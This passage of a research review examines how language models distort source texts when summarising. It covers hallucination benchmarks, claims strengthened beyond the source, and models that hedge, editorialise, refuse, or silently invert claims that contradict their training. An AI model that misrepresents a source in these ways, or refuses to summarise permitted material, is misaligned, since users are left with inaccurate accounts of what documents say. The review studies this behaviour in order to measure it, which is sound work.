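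Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the passages being summarised. On the August 2025 version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the best models hallucinated in fewer than 1% of summaries. So many models had similar scores near the top that Vectara replaced the 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and Vectara classes about half as complex, such as a reference manual for an electronic device. When the new version launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were all above 10%.

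The new rates are higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and they tend to rise with article length. Length may matter partly because the 20% rule allows longer summaries for longer articles, and a longer summary has more chances to include a bad claim.

Detectors can also be wrong, and Vectara's own researchers doubted the available ones. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) cites the limitations of existing detection methods as the reason for building FaithJudge, a judge model whose prompt contains examples of hallucinations that people have marked. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that the software has fetched.) FaithJudge's leaderboard covers summaries, answers to questions and prose written from structured data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists hallucination rates for twelve models, from 6.26%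 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen 2.5 72B. GPT-4o had a rate of 15.85% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16.05%.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark covers a wider range of tasks. Jacovi and colleagues had people write 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request to summarise it, rewrite it or answer a question about it. They checked by hand that every prompt also told the model to use only the document. The wording of this instruction varies, and one example is "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." They left out requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, which probably removed many of the cases where a model might infer too much.

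A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim in it that needs support, however long the response is. Judge models also check whether the response meets the request, because a model could otherwise score well by being vague. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges" which affected its revenue. The document supports this reply, which still fails because it is too vague.

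If a model scores 70% on the benchmark, the other 30% includes evasive responses, misreadings of the document and grounded responses that the judges failed by mistake, as well as responses with added facts. The judges often made mistakes in the first version of the benchmark. Jacovi and colleagues tested the three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on about 400 responses that people had labelled. With the best prompt for each, the judges passed between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded responses and failed between 5% and 17% of the grounded ones. At those rates, a perfectly faithful model would have scored about 89% on average.

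*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second version and reports that its judges are much better. The scores below, published in December 2025, have a margin of error of two or three points either way. The last column comes from a separate test in the same suite, in which models answer factual questions from memory.

| Model | Grounding score | Questions answered from memory |
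|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
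| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% | 15.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

The table gives little sign that more knowledgeable models add more claims, as one might expect if added claims come from parametric knowledge. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.3, where 1 would mean that they put the models in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. With only 15 models, that could easily be chance, but it does not suggest that better-informed models are less faithful. Whether a model keeps to a document seems to depend more on how its developers trained it to use documents than on how much it has memorised.

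Newer models do not reliably score better on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro answers far more questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it scores five points lower on grounding, a gap larger than the margin of error. GPT-5.1 scores almost 20 points below GPT-5. These scores and Vectara's launch figures predate the models released in 2026, so they are not direct evidence about those models.

Much of the gap between these failure rates and the lower rates of 0% and 6% in Mohammadi's test could come from the unit of counting. If a typical response made 20 independent claims, a number assumed for illustration, and nothing else could cause a failure, a 98.5% chance of support for each claim would produce Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74%. A chance of about 94% would produce o4-mini's 29%.

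### Whether reasoning models do worse

Vectara notes that many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have hallucination rates above 10% on its new leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, has a much lower rate. This difference alone doesn't show that reasoning makes models embellish.

The other results don't support this. On Vectara's old articles, the reasoning model o3-mini-high had one of the lowest rates, 0.8%. Under FaithJudge, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 are among the three best of the twelve models on the poster. O3-mini-high (12.52%) is close to GPT-4.1 (11.94%), which is not a reasoning model. On FACTS Grounding, o3 and o4-mini score well below GPT-4.1, but GPT-5, another reasoning model from the same company, scores 24 points above GPT-4.1.

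These comparisons are all between models that differ in size and training as well as in whether they reason. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require running one model on the same passages with reasoning switched on and off. Without such a test, Vectara's figures show at most that reasoning does not prevent a model from writing unfaithful summaries of long, difficult text.

### Summarising a topic that the documents do not discuss

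An older experiment tests gap-filling more directly. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations, each about 750 words long, and asked for a bullet-point summary of what each set contained on a particular subtopic. In 250 cases, the subtopic fitted the general theme but none of the documents discussed it. The prompt told the models to output "No insights found" if they found nothing relevant.

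GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary in about 79% of the cases where it should have declined, and GPT-4o did so in about 44%. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five models, correctly declined 71% of the time on news articles. Most models declined less often as the number of documents grew, and refusal rates fell most steeply for conversations.

These are old models, and the two from OpenAI were the worst of the group. The nearest equivalent test of a more recent model is Mohammadi's uncovered parts, where Haiku 4.5, when instructed to admit gaps, almost never filled them. Progress in the models cannot fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from the same generation as the one that declined 71% of the time, made unsupported claims on only 6% to 9% of Mohammadi's uncovered parts. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. Mohammadi's reference material was short,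 so it was easy to check whether it contained an English test score, for example. Belem and colleagues' models had to search several documents on the right general subject and decide that nothing in them was close enough.

In the same experiment, when the documents did discuss the subtopic, up to 45% of the content of news summaries and up to 75% of the content of conversation summaries counted as hallucinated. These figures are easy to misread because they include bullet points that are true to the documents but vague, repetitive or off the subtopic. Belem and colleagues listed the points that a correct summary should contain and counted every bullet point that matched none of them as an error.

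They therefore read more than 700 bullet points themselves and classified the errors, allowing one error to belong to several classes. In the news summaries, fabrications made up 0% to 9% of each model's errors. Points that distorted a detail in the documents, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim, made up 9% to 37%. Most of the rest were uninformative or off the subtopic. The counts are small, at 25 to 60 errors per model in each setting, and fabrications are hard to spot because they often change the wording only slightly. Even so, models with relevant material to work from seldom invented anything outright.

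Belem and colleagues also tried to repair summaries after the models had written them. They tested four methods on the output of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B, using sets of two documents:

- keep only the first five bullet points
- delete bullet points unrelated to the subtopic
- delete those that merely restate the subtopic
- delete repeated ones

Belem and colleagues measured the effect of the repairs with the F1 score, which rises when a summary includes the right points and falls when it includes wrong ones. No method changed the score by more than three percentage points. Cutting the list to five bullet points helped most, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o on news, probably because later bullet points were less likely to be accurate. Deleting unrelated points, which was aimed at one of the most common errors, lowered the score on news for all three models. Belem and colleagues suspect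 that the language model they used was not good enough at identifying those points. Overall, the repairs removed up to 7 percentage points of hallucinated content but also up to 6 points of relevant content.

### Whether missing instructions are the main cause

In Mohammadi's test, the missing instruction was the main cause, because adding it removed almost all the gap-filling. He cites similar work by Setiawan (2026), who found that an instruction to abstain works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading.

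The evidence does not show that models now add facts mainly because prompts lack an instruction to use only the source. Every prompt on Vectara's new leaderboard and in FACTS Grounding contains that instruction, and models still fail on at least 3% of Vectara's summaries and at least a quarter of the FACTS responses. Neither benchmark tests prompts without the instruction, so the results can't show how much it helps, but they do show that it does not bring failures close to zero on long documents. Belem and colleagues' tests with absent subtopics support this for 2024 models, which were explicitly allowed to report that they had found nothing but often wrote a summary instead.

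The leaderboards combine every type of fault in one figure, so they don't show how many of the remaining failures are added facts. In the two studies that did sort the faults, Mohammadi's and Belem and colleagues', outright additions were a small share of what was left. That makes the claim plausible for short material with an obvious gap. For a summary of a long report, the instruction is still worth including, but a reader who needs a summary with no added facts would have to check it against the report.

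## Claims made stronger or broader than the source

When Mohammadi told two models to answer only from the supplied material, most of the remaining faults were claims stronger than the material supported. A model can strengthen a claim without adding outside facts by dropping a "may" or changing the tense of a verb, and the result still looks like the source text.

Two studies examine this directly. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether summaries of scientific papers state the results more broadly than the papers do. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured whether a text sounds more or less certain after a model rewrites it. (Catarina Belem also led the 2024 study of summaries on subtopics that the documents did not discuss.)

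### Small edits that strengthen a claim

Each example below comes from one of the two studies and shows a different kind of edit.

| Edit | Source text | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a hedge | Peer influence and the culture of a medical specialty "appears to be" important in antibiotic decisions | The decision "is heavily influenced" by them (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats of one type | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
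| Specific finding to generic | Weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide were "superior to placebo" for blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Description to advice | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet" to prevent further heart disease | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

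The coffee example changes little more than the tense, but replacing "did not" with "does not" turns a result about the people in the trial into a general claim about coffee. The dulaglutide example omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, and adds that the drug is safe. The edit to the diet sentence is milder, because the researchers had already supported using the diet. A count of strengthened claims gives all three examples the same weight.

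### Broad conclusions in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They tested four older models first, starting in January 2024, and six newer ones in March 2025. Their source texts included the 25 most recent research abstracts, as of December 2023, from each of eight journals. Four were general medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and four covered many sciences, such as *Nature*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these 200 abstracts and 600 summaries of full articles about clinical studies.

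The researchers compared three prompts for the abstracts. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary. The systematic prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had produced the most accurate answers in an earlier study of prompts. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

They called a text's conclusion "generalised" if its statements of results included at least one of the following:

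- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients"

All other conclusions counted as "restricted". Two experts coded every text using criteria fixed in advance. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. People can therefore apply these categories far more consistently than they can judge how certain a sentence sounds.

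The main measure is the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the number of abstracts that already had one. The table shows this net increase in percentage points for the 100 medical abstracts. A dash means the combination was not tested.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
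| Llama 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |

In the study's most quoted result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. DeepSeek had the lowest rate, with the simple prompt, and Llama 3.3 had the highest, with the accuracy prompt. Since 20 of the medical abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, the largest possible increase was 80 points, and Llama 3.3 came close to it.

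The increase in generalised conclusions appeared almost only in summaries of medical abstracts. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, so models could add one to only 12. With the simple prompt, the four older models produced between 5 fewer and 3 more generalised conclusions than the abstracts contained. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical abstracts.

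Peters and Chin-Yee report separate counts for the three features only for the older models. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic claim in 51 of 200 summaries, changed past tense to present in 41 and added a recommendation in 5. Recommendations were similarly rare for the other three older models.

The total for GPT-4 Turbo was 41, the same as the number of tense changes, and the two figures match in every other breakdown. This is probably because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations nearly always are. If an abstract already stated a result in the present tense, its summary could also introduce a generic without adding to the total. In practice, the headline measure counts summaries that state a result in the present tense when the abstract never does.

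### Whether newer models are worse

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralise more. The table supports this within two families. With the simple prompt, the increase was 31 points for Llama 2 and 69 for Llama 3.3, and it went from −1 for Claude 2 to 11 and then 20 for the later Claude models. OpenAI's models show no steady trend, with increases of 30 for GPT-4 Turbo, 45 for ChatGPT-4o and 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. DeepSeek's increase of 26 is smaller than those of two of the older models.

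Some of the paper's contrast between older and newer models comes from its choice of texts. When it compares how often individual summaries introduced a generalised conclusion, it uses all 200 abstracts for the older models but, for the newer models, only the medical ones, where there was more room for an increase.

Peters and Chin-Yee also report that six of the ten models differed significantly from the original abstracts and that no Claude model did. One of the six is ChatGPT-4.5, but its p-value of 0.047 is above the 0.025 threshold they had set to allow for multiple tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.064, is also above the threshold, and its increase is only one point smaller than ChatGPT-4.5's, so there is no good reason to treat these two models differently. Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did score lower than the rest, at least with the simple prompt.

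The paper's largest figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are the share of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the share without one. With the simple prompt, 89% of Llama 3.3's summaries had a generalised conclusion, compared with 20% of the medical abstracts. The share is about 4.5 times as high for the summaries, but the odds are about 32 times as high (8.1 compared with 0.25). After adjusting for prompt, temperature and repeated tests, Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 39 for this model.

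### Comparison with summaries by people

People also overstate research findings, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared some of the models with human writers. They used 100 clinical articles that medical experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for an expert audience. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained a generalised conclusion. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

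If, hypothetically, 30% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did too. The models would then have overgeneralised a little over twice as often as the experts, not nearly five times as often.

The combined ratio also averages over large differences between models. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Half of the 600 model summaries came from three runs of ChatGPT-4 on the same articles. The comparison included no Claude or Llama models, so it left out both the lowest and the highest scorers on abstracts. The sample of human summaries is just as narrow. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, which have more reason to promote a finding, might overgeneralise more than these experts did.

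### When asking for accuracy makes summaries broader

With the accuracy prompt, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times those with the simple prompt (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The systematic prompt made no significant difference overall. The accuracy prompt's effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek's increase in generalised conclusions went from 26 points to 67, Llama 3.3's went only from 69 to 73, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4.

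Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with "ironic rebound" in human psychology, in which trying not to think of something brings it to mind. On this account, mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt makes them more likely. They did not test the idea, and they warn against treating models as if they had human minds. Researchers could test it by phrasing the instruction positively, such as "keep every result as specific as it is in the abstract", and checking whether the effect disappears.

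A simpler possible explanation is that a request for accuracy might lead a model to write a longer summary or add a closing sentence on what the study found. Either would give the model more chances to include a present-tense claim, and one such claim is enough for the whole summary to count as generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee did not include length in their statistical model, so the published analysis cannot rule this out.

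The result is still a reason to word instructions carefully, because a ban on inaccuracies does not rule out true additions or true claims that are broader than the abstract. This study did not test an instruction to use only the source text.

### Whether a generic is a mistake

One could object that the models are simply writing ordinary scientific English, and that a strict coding scheme makes this look like an error. Generics are a normal way to talk about science. A doctor who says "statins reduce heart attacks" does not mean that they do so for everyone, and few listeners would take it that way. By Peters and Chin-Yee's count, just over half of the 200 abstracts, which were written by scientists, already had a generalised conclusion.

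Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of the objection. They say that generalising from evidence is essential to science, that generics can make complex findings easier to understand, and that readers often want to know what a result means for them now. But they judge summaries against the source text, and they argue that if a user asks only for a summary, any change in the scope of a claim is a fault.

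That standard fits an explicit instruction to add nothing, but the harm depends on how people read the result. A generic such as "Children like sweets" does not specify whether it means some, most or all children, so one reader may take the coffee sentence as a report of a trial and another as a fact about coffee. The study did not ask readers what they understood, so its rates reliably count changes in form but give only an upper limit on how often those changes would mislead someone.

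The objection does not explain the differences between models, or between models and the *Journal Watch* experts, because the same coding applied to all of them. It also does not excuse the dulaglutide summary, because a doctor reading that summary cannot tell that the finding concerned two particular doses over 26 weeks.

### Measuring certainty directly

A summary can stay in the past tense and still sound too sure of itself. "The supplement may have helped" and "the supplement clearly helped" are both restricted conclusions under Peters and Chin-Yee's rules. Belem and colleagues compare the certainty of the two texts instead. If *c* is the certainty a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

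*δ* = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

A positive *δ* means that the rewrite sounds more certain, and a negative *δ* that it sounds less certain. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which the two differ:

*Certainty distortion* = rewrites with *δ* ≠ 0 ÷ all rewrites

If a model rewrites 100 sentences and makes 30 sound more certain and 15 less certain, it has distorted 45% of them and strengthened claims twice as often as it softened them.

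No one can measure *c* directly. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to score one sentence at a time, but the scores barely change when a fairly confident sentence becomes more so. One classifier gave "suggested the importance" of a disease process a certainty of 0.997 and "strongly support the importance" 0.999. Belem and colleagues therefore used a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, to compare the source and rewrite without labels showing which was which. It chose from five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B" with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts, and counted the pair as a tie if the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions.

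To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people rate 20 pairs each, from a pool of 240. The people agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25. The researchers then measured how closely each rater's answers followed the average of the other people's, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average person scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47, so the judge is a better guide to the typical reader than a single person is. But readers disagree so much about small shifts that no judge could settle whether a particular sentence has changed.

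The judge also finds differences in certainty where there should be none. An early version of its prompt correctly identified 99 of 100 sentences that Belem and colleagues had made less certain and 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. But it also rated the rewrite as more certain in 9 of 100 pairs intended to be equally certain, and as less certain in 4. Some of those differences may be real, since the researchers agreed poorly on such pairs. Even so, distortion rates near 13% may be mostly noise.

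### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem and colleagues used 397 sentences that report scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which they chose for their hedged wording. The models paraphrased both sets, rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language. The table shows the share of rewrites whose certainty rose or fell.

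| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

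These rates describe default behaviour, because the basic prompts asked for a rewrite without telling the model to keep the source's level of certainty. The prompt for simplifying X-ray sentences came closest, by banning new "findings or interpretations". Four of the five models had their lowest rate on that task, although the task itself could explain the difference.

The prompt for paraphrasing science, by contrast, told the model to "avoid copying phrases from the provided text", which makes it harder to keep a phrase such as "may be". The X-ray paraphrasing prompt had no such rule, and this could account for some of the gap between the two subjects. Another reason, Belem and colleagues suggest, is that models may know standard phrasings for general scientific claims but have no prior information about a particular patient's lungs.

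Most of the changes were small. If only the judge's "clearly" verdicts count, distortion in news rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4–16%. An older classifier, used as a second judge, also gave lower rates for the same five models on news, at 29–42%. The 75% figure includes any shift in certainty, so 16% is a better guide to how often an ordinary reader would plainly notice one.

Most of the five models strengthened claims more often than they softened them. On scientific text, the ratio of strengthened to softened claims was 1.5 to 2 for three models and about 1 for GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3. On X-ray reports, the ratio was 1.5 to 3 for four models, while Llama 3.3 softened claims more often than it strengthened them.

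A hedged sentence has more room to become stronger, so Belem and colleagues also compared equal numbers of the most hedged and the most confident sentences. On scientific text, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the hedged sentences and softened only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite even strengthened about a fifth of the confident sentences. In one paraphrase, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

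News style does not seem to fully explain the highest rates, even though journalists also write "scientists have discovered". When Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to real news sentences about the same findings, the rate was 23.9%, about half that of the best model. The comparison is rough, because the journalists had not received the same instructions and may have known more about the research.

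### Larger models and longer texts

The five models in the table are mostly small. In some families, larger versions distorted less. On news rewriting, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. On X-ray paraphrases, the three models' rates were within about two percentage points of each other. The full GPT-5.4 model distorted 46.1% of news rewrites, slightly more than its smallest version, but about two thirds of the full model's changes made the sentence less certain.

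These models are newer than any that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, but the results do not show whether the trend they reported has continued, because the two studies measure different things. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both. With Peters and Chin-Yee's simple prompt, it introduced a generalised conclusion in 71 of 100 medical summaries and removed one in only 2, but in Belem and colleagues' tests on scientific sentences, it raised certainty about as often as it lowered it. The two measures can differ because a model can move a result into the present tense and still keep the "may". The recommendation to use Claude for summarising science does not extend to these models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the two highest rates in news style.

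Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, with 500 academic abstracts that the models paraphrased or summarised in one sentence and 800 sets of X-ray findings. The judge first matched each claim to its counterpart in the new text. It rated 15% to 25% of matched claims from the abstracts as changed in certainty, with strengthening 3 to 11 times as common as softening. For X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of matched claims changed. Strengthening outnumbered softening by much more in abstracts than in single sentences, which is closer to what Peters and Chin-Yee found. But Belem and colleagues have not validated this version of the judge against human ratings, and they describe the results as initial evidence.

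### Repeated paraphrasing and temperature

If a model paraphrases its own paraphrase, a weakened hedge can disappear. Belem and colleagues give an example in which "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The last version presents as fact a diagnosis that the radiologist had only raised as a possibility.

Each model paraphrased a sentence five times in a row, and every version was compared with the original. On X-ray sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of strengthened sentences grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first paraphrase and the fifth, while the share of softened ones stayed almost flat. On scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off.

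One reason for the difference may be that the X-ray reports have more hedges to lose. They contain 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. Belem and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Other studies of repeated rewriting track changes in facts and emphasis.

The two studies disagree about temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature zero than at 0.7, and they recommend zero for important summaries. Belem and colleagues compared temperature zero with temperature 1, with sampling at 1 restricted to the more probable words. At zero, distortion on scientific text was 9% to 20% higher, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes increased certainty.

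The difference could come from the models, the tasks or the measures, and neither study separates them. A low temperature helps if the model's most probable wording keeps the source's qualifications, but if that wording is an overstatement such as "researchers have discovered", a low temperature makes the error more regular. Users therefore cannot assume that temperature zero will preserve a hedge. Running the prompt again is no remedy either, since Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference when they repeated their tests.

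### Possible causes

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that preference training plays a part. People who compare answers may prefer the one that sounds confident and widely applicable, and a model trained on their choices would learn to write that way. They also mention "catastrophic forgetting", in which later training damages a skill the model already had. Their experiment only compares finished outputs, so it tests neither explanation.

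They support the first indirectly by pointing out that ChatGPT-4.5 was still a research preview and overgeneralised less than the other new models. This evidence is weak because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were finished products, and both had smaller increases than ChatGPT-4.5 with the simple prompt.

Belem and colleagues asked each model for its opinion of every scientific claim and found no meaningful relationship between those opinions and the changes in certainty (Kendall's tau was about −0.1). This rules out the explanation that models strengthen claims they agree with and soften those they doubt. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound certain, but hedges lost in shortening don't explain all of the strengthening. In news style, several models still strengthened 45% to 55% of the sentences whose length changed by no more than one word.

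Two main explanations remain. Models may have learned the conventions of different kinds of writing, such as the confident tone of science journalism, and apply them whatever the source text says. This fits the high rates in news style but explains plain paraphrases less well. The other explanation is again preference training. Belem and colleagues cite work on question answering in which models came to prefer expressions of certainty after this stage. Testing whether the same happens in rewriting would require comparing one model's rewrites of the same source sentences before and after preference training, which neither study did.

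### Telling the model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for scientific text, one on top of another:

- keep the meaning of the source text
- do not hallucinate
- keep claims as certain as they are in the source text

With the basic paraphrasing prompt, the five models strengthened an average of 26.7% of sentences. Adding the first instruction reduced this to 25.8%, adding the second reduced it to 24.6%, and adding the third, which names certainty, reduced it to 19.4%. The third instruction lowered the rate by more than the first two combined. Changing "may" to "is" arguably keeps the meaning and invents nothing, so the first two instructions don't clearly forbid it.

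The second instruction resembles Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt, since both tell the model to avoid errors without defining them. It did not increase errors here, so it is less likely that prohibiting errors always makes them more common. However, the models and the measure were different, and the instruction was never tested alone.

With all three instructions, total distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting. Strengthening and softening were then about equally common, so the average level of certainty across a large batch would be about right. But there would still be about a 40% chance that the judge would find any single paraphrase more certain or less certain than the original.

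## Claims softened, corrected or reversed

A model can also weaken a claim from the source text, add a correction to it, or report its opposite, although models more commonly strengthen claims. This can happen when the source text contradicts what the model learned in training, or when the user asks for a version that will withstand criticism. Zahraei and colleagues tested models on documents that contradict their training. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to authors' claims when a model revises a paper for its critics.

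### Documents that contradict a model's training

In one of Zahraei and colleagues' 940 document pairs, the accepted claim is that infants should sleep on their backs and the conflicting claim is that they should sleep on their stomachs. The pairs cover three groups of topics:

- **Safety (386 pairs):** 104 pairs on health or science misinformation and 282 on stereotypes about social groups.
- **Facts and mathematics (248 pairs):** for example, whether the Sun orbits the Earth.
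- **Contested questions (306 pairs):** history, politics and unsettled science. These are controls, because Zahraei and colleagues expected models to have no firm view on them.

The basic prompt asks for a one-sentence summary. A judge model then gives each output one of eight labels. The invented examples below show how each label would apply to a document that says a study "confirmed" that the Sun orbits the Earth.

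| Label | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Faithful |
| Separate disclaimer | The same sentence, followed by "[Note: this contradicts established astronomy.]" | Faithful |
| Hedging | "A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Unfaithful |
| Editorial label | "A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Unfaithful |
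| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun." | Unfaithful |
| Reframing | "This satirical text imagines that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Unfaithful |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | Unfaithful |
| Silent inversion | "A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." | Unfaithful |

The main measure is the FaithGap:

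*FaithGap* = share of faithful outputs on accepted claims − share of faithful outputs on conflicting claims

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0% of the documents with accepted claims and 66.7% of those with conflicting claims, so its FaithGap is 32.3 percentage points. A gap of zero means that the model is equally faithful to both versions, but both rates could still be low, so the gap needs to be read alongside them.

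### How large the gap is

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 models from eight families, including several versions of the same model from different stages of training. With the basic prompt, every model had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Every model was also faithful to at least 94% of the documents with accepted claims, so they were all able to summarise this kind of text.

The gap averaged 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and about zero on contested questions. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that models alter a claim only when they have a confident belief that it is false. But one of the contested documents says the Armenian genocide is exaggerated for political purposes, a claim models have presumably learned to reject. If they report such claims as written, a confident belief may not be enough to trigger a change.

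In every family with two sizes, the larger finished model had the larger gap. The gap rose from 7.2 to 26.1 points between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but only from 10.7 to 13.5 between the 12-billion and 27-billion versions of Gemma 3. Zahraei and colleagues call this a "reverse scaling law", a strong term given that they compared only two sizes per family.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the summary widened the gap in faithfulness between accepted and conflicting claims in 17 of the 22 models. The gap grew most in Llama 3.1 70B, from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap barely changed, but only because its faithfulness fell for both, to 42.4% for accepted claims and 10.3% for conflicting ones. It often treated the documents as parody or thought experiments.

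The gap also appears when models answer questions instead of summarising. Zahraei and colleagues asked a question about each document with the instruction "Do not add your own knowledge or judgment." Across 19 open models, the average gap on safety topics was still 30.6 points. When they asked for the conclusion exactly as the document stated it, most open models had smaller gaps, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap was 45.4 points, the largest in the study.

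These results come from one output per document and from models that are no longer the newest. Zahraei and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the other tasks, but left both models out because they returned empty or unusable outputs.

### The effect of preference training

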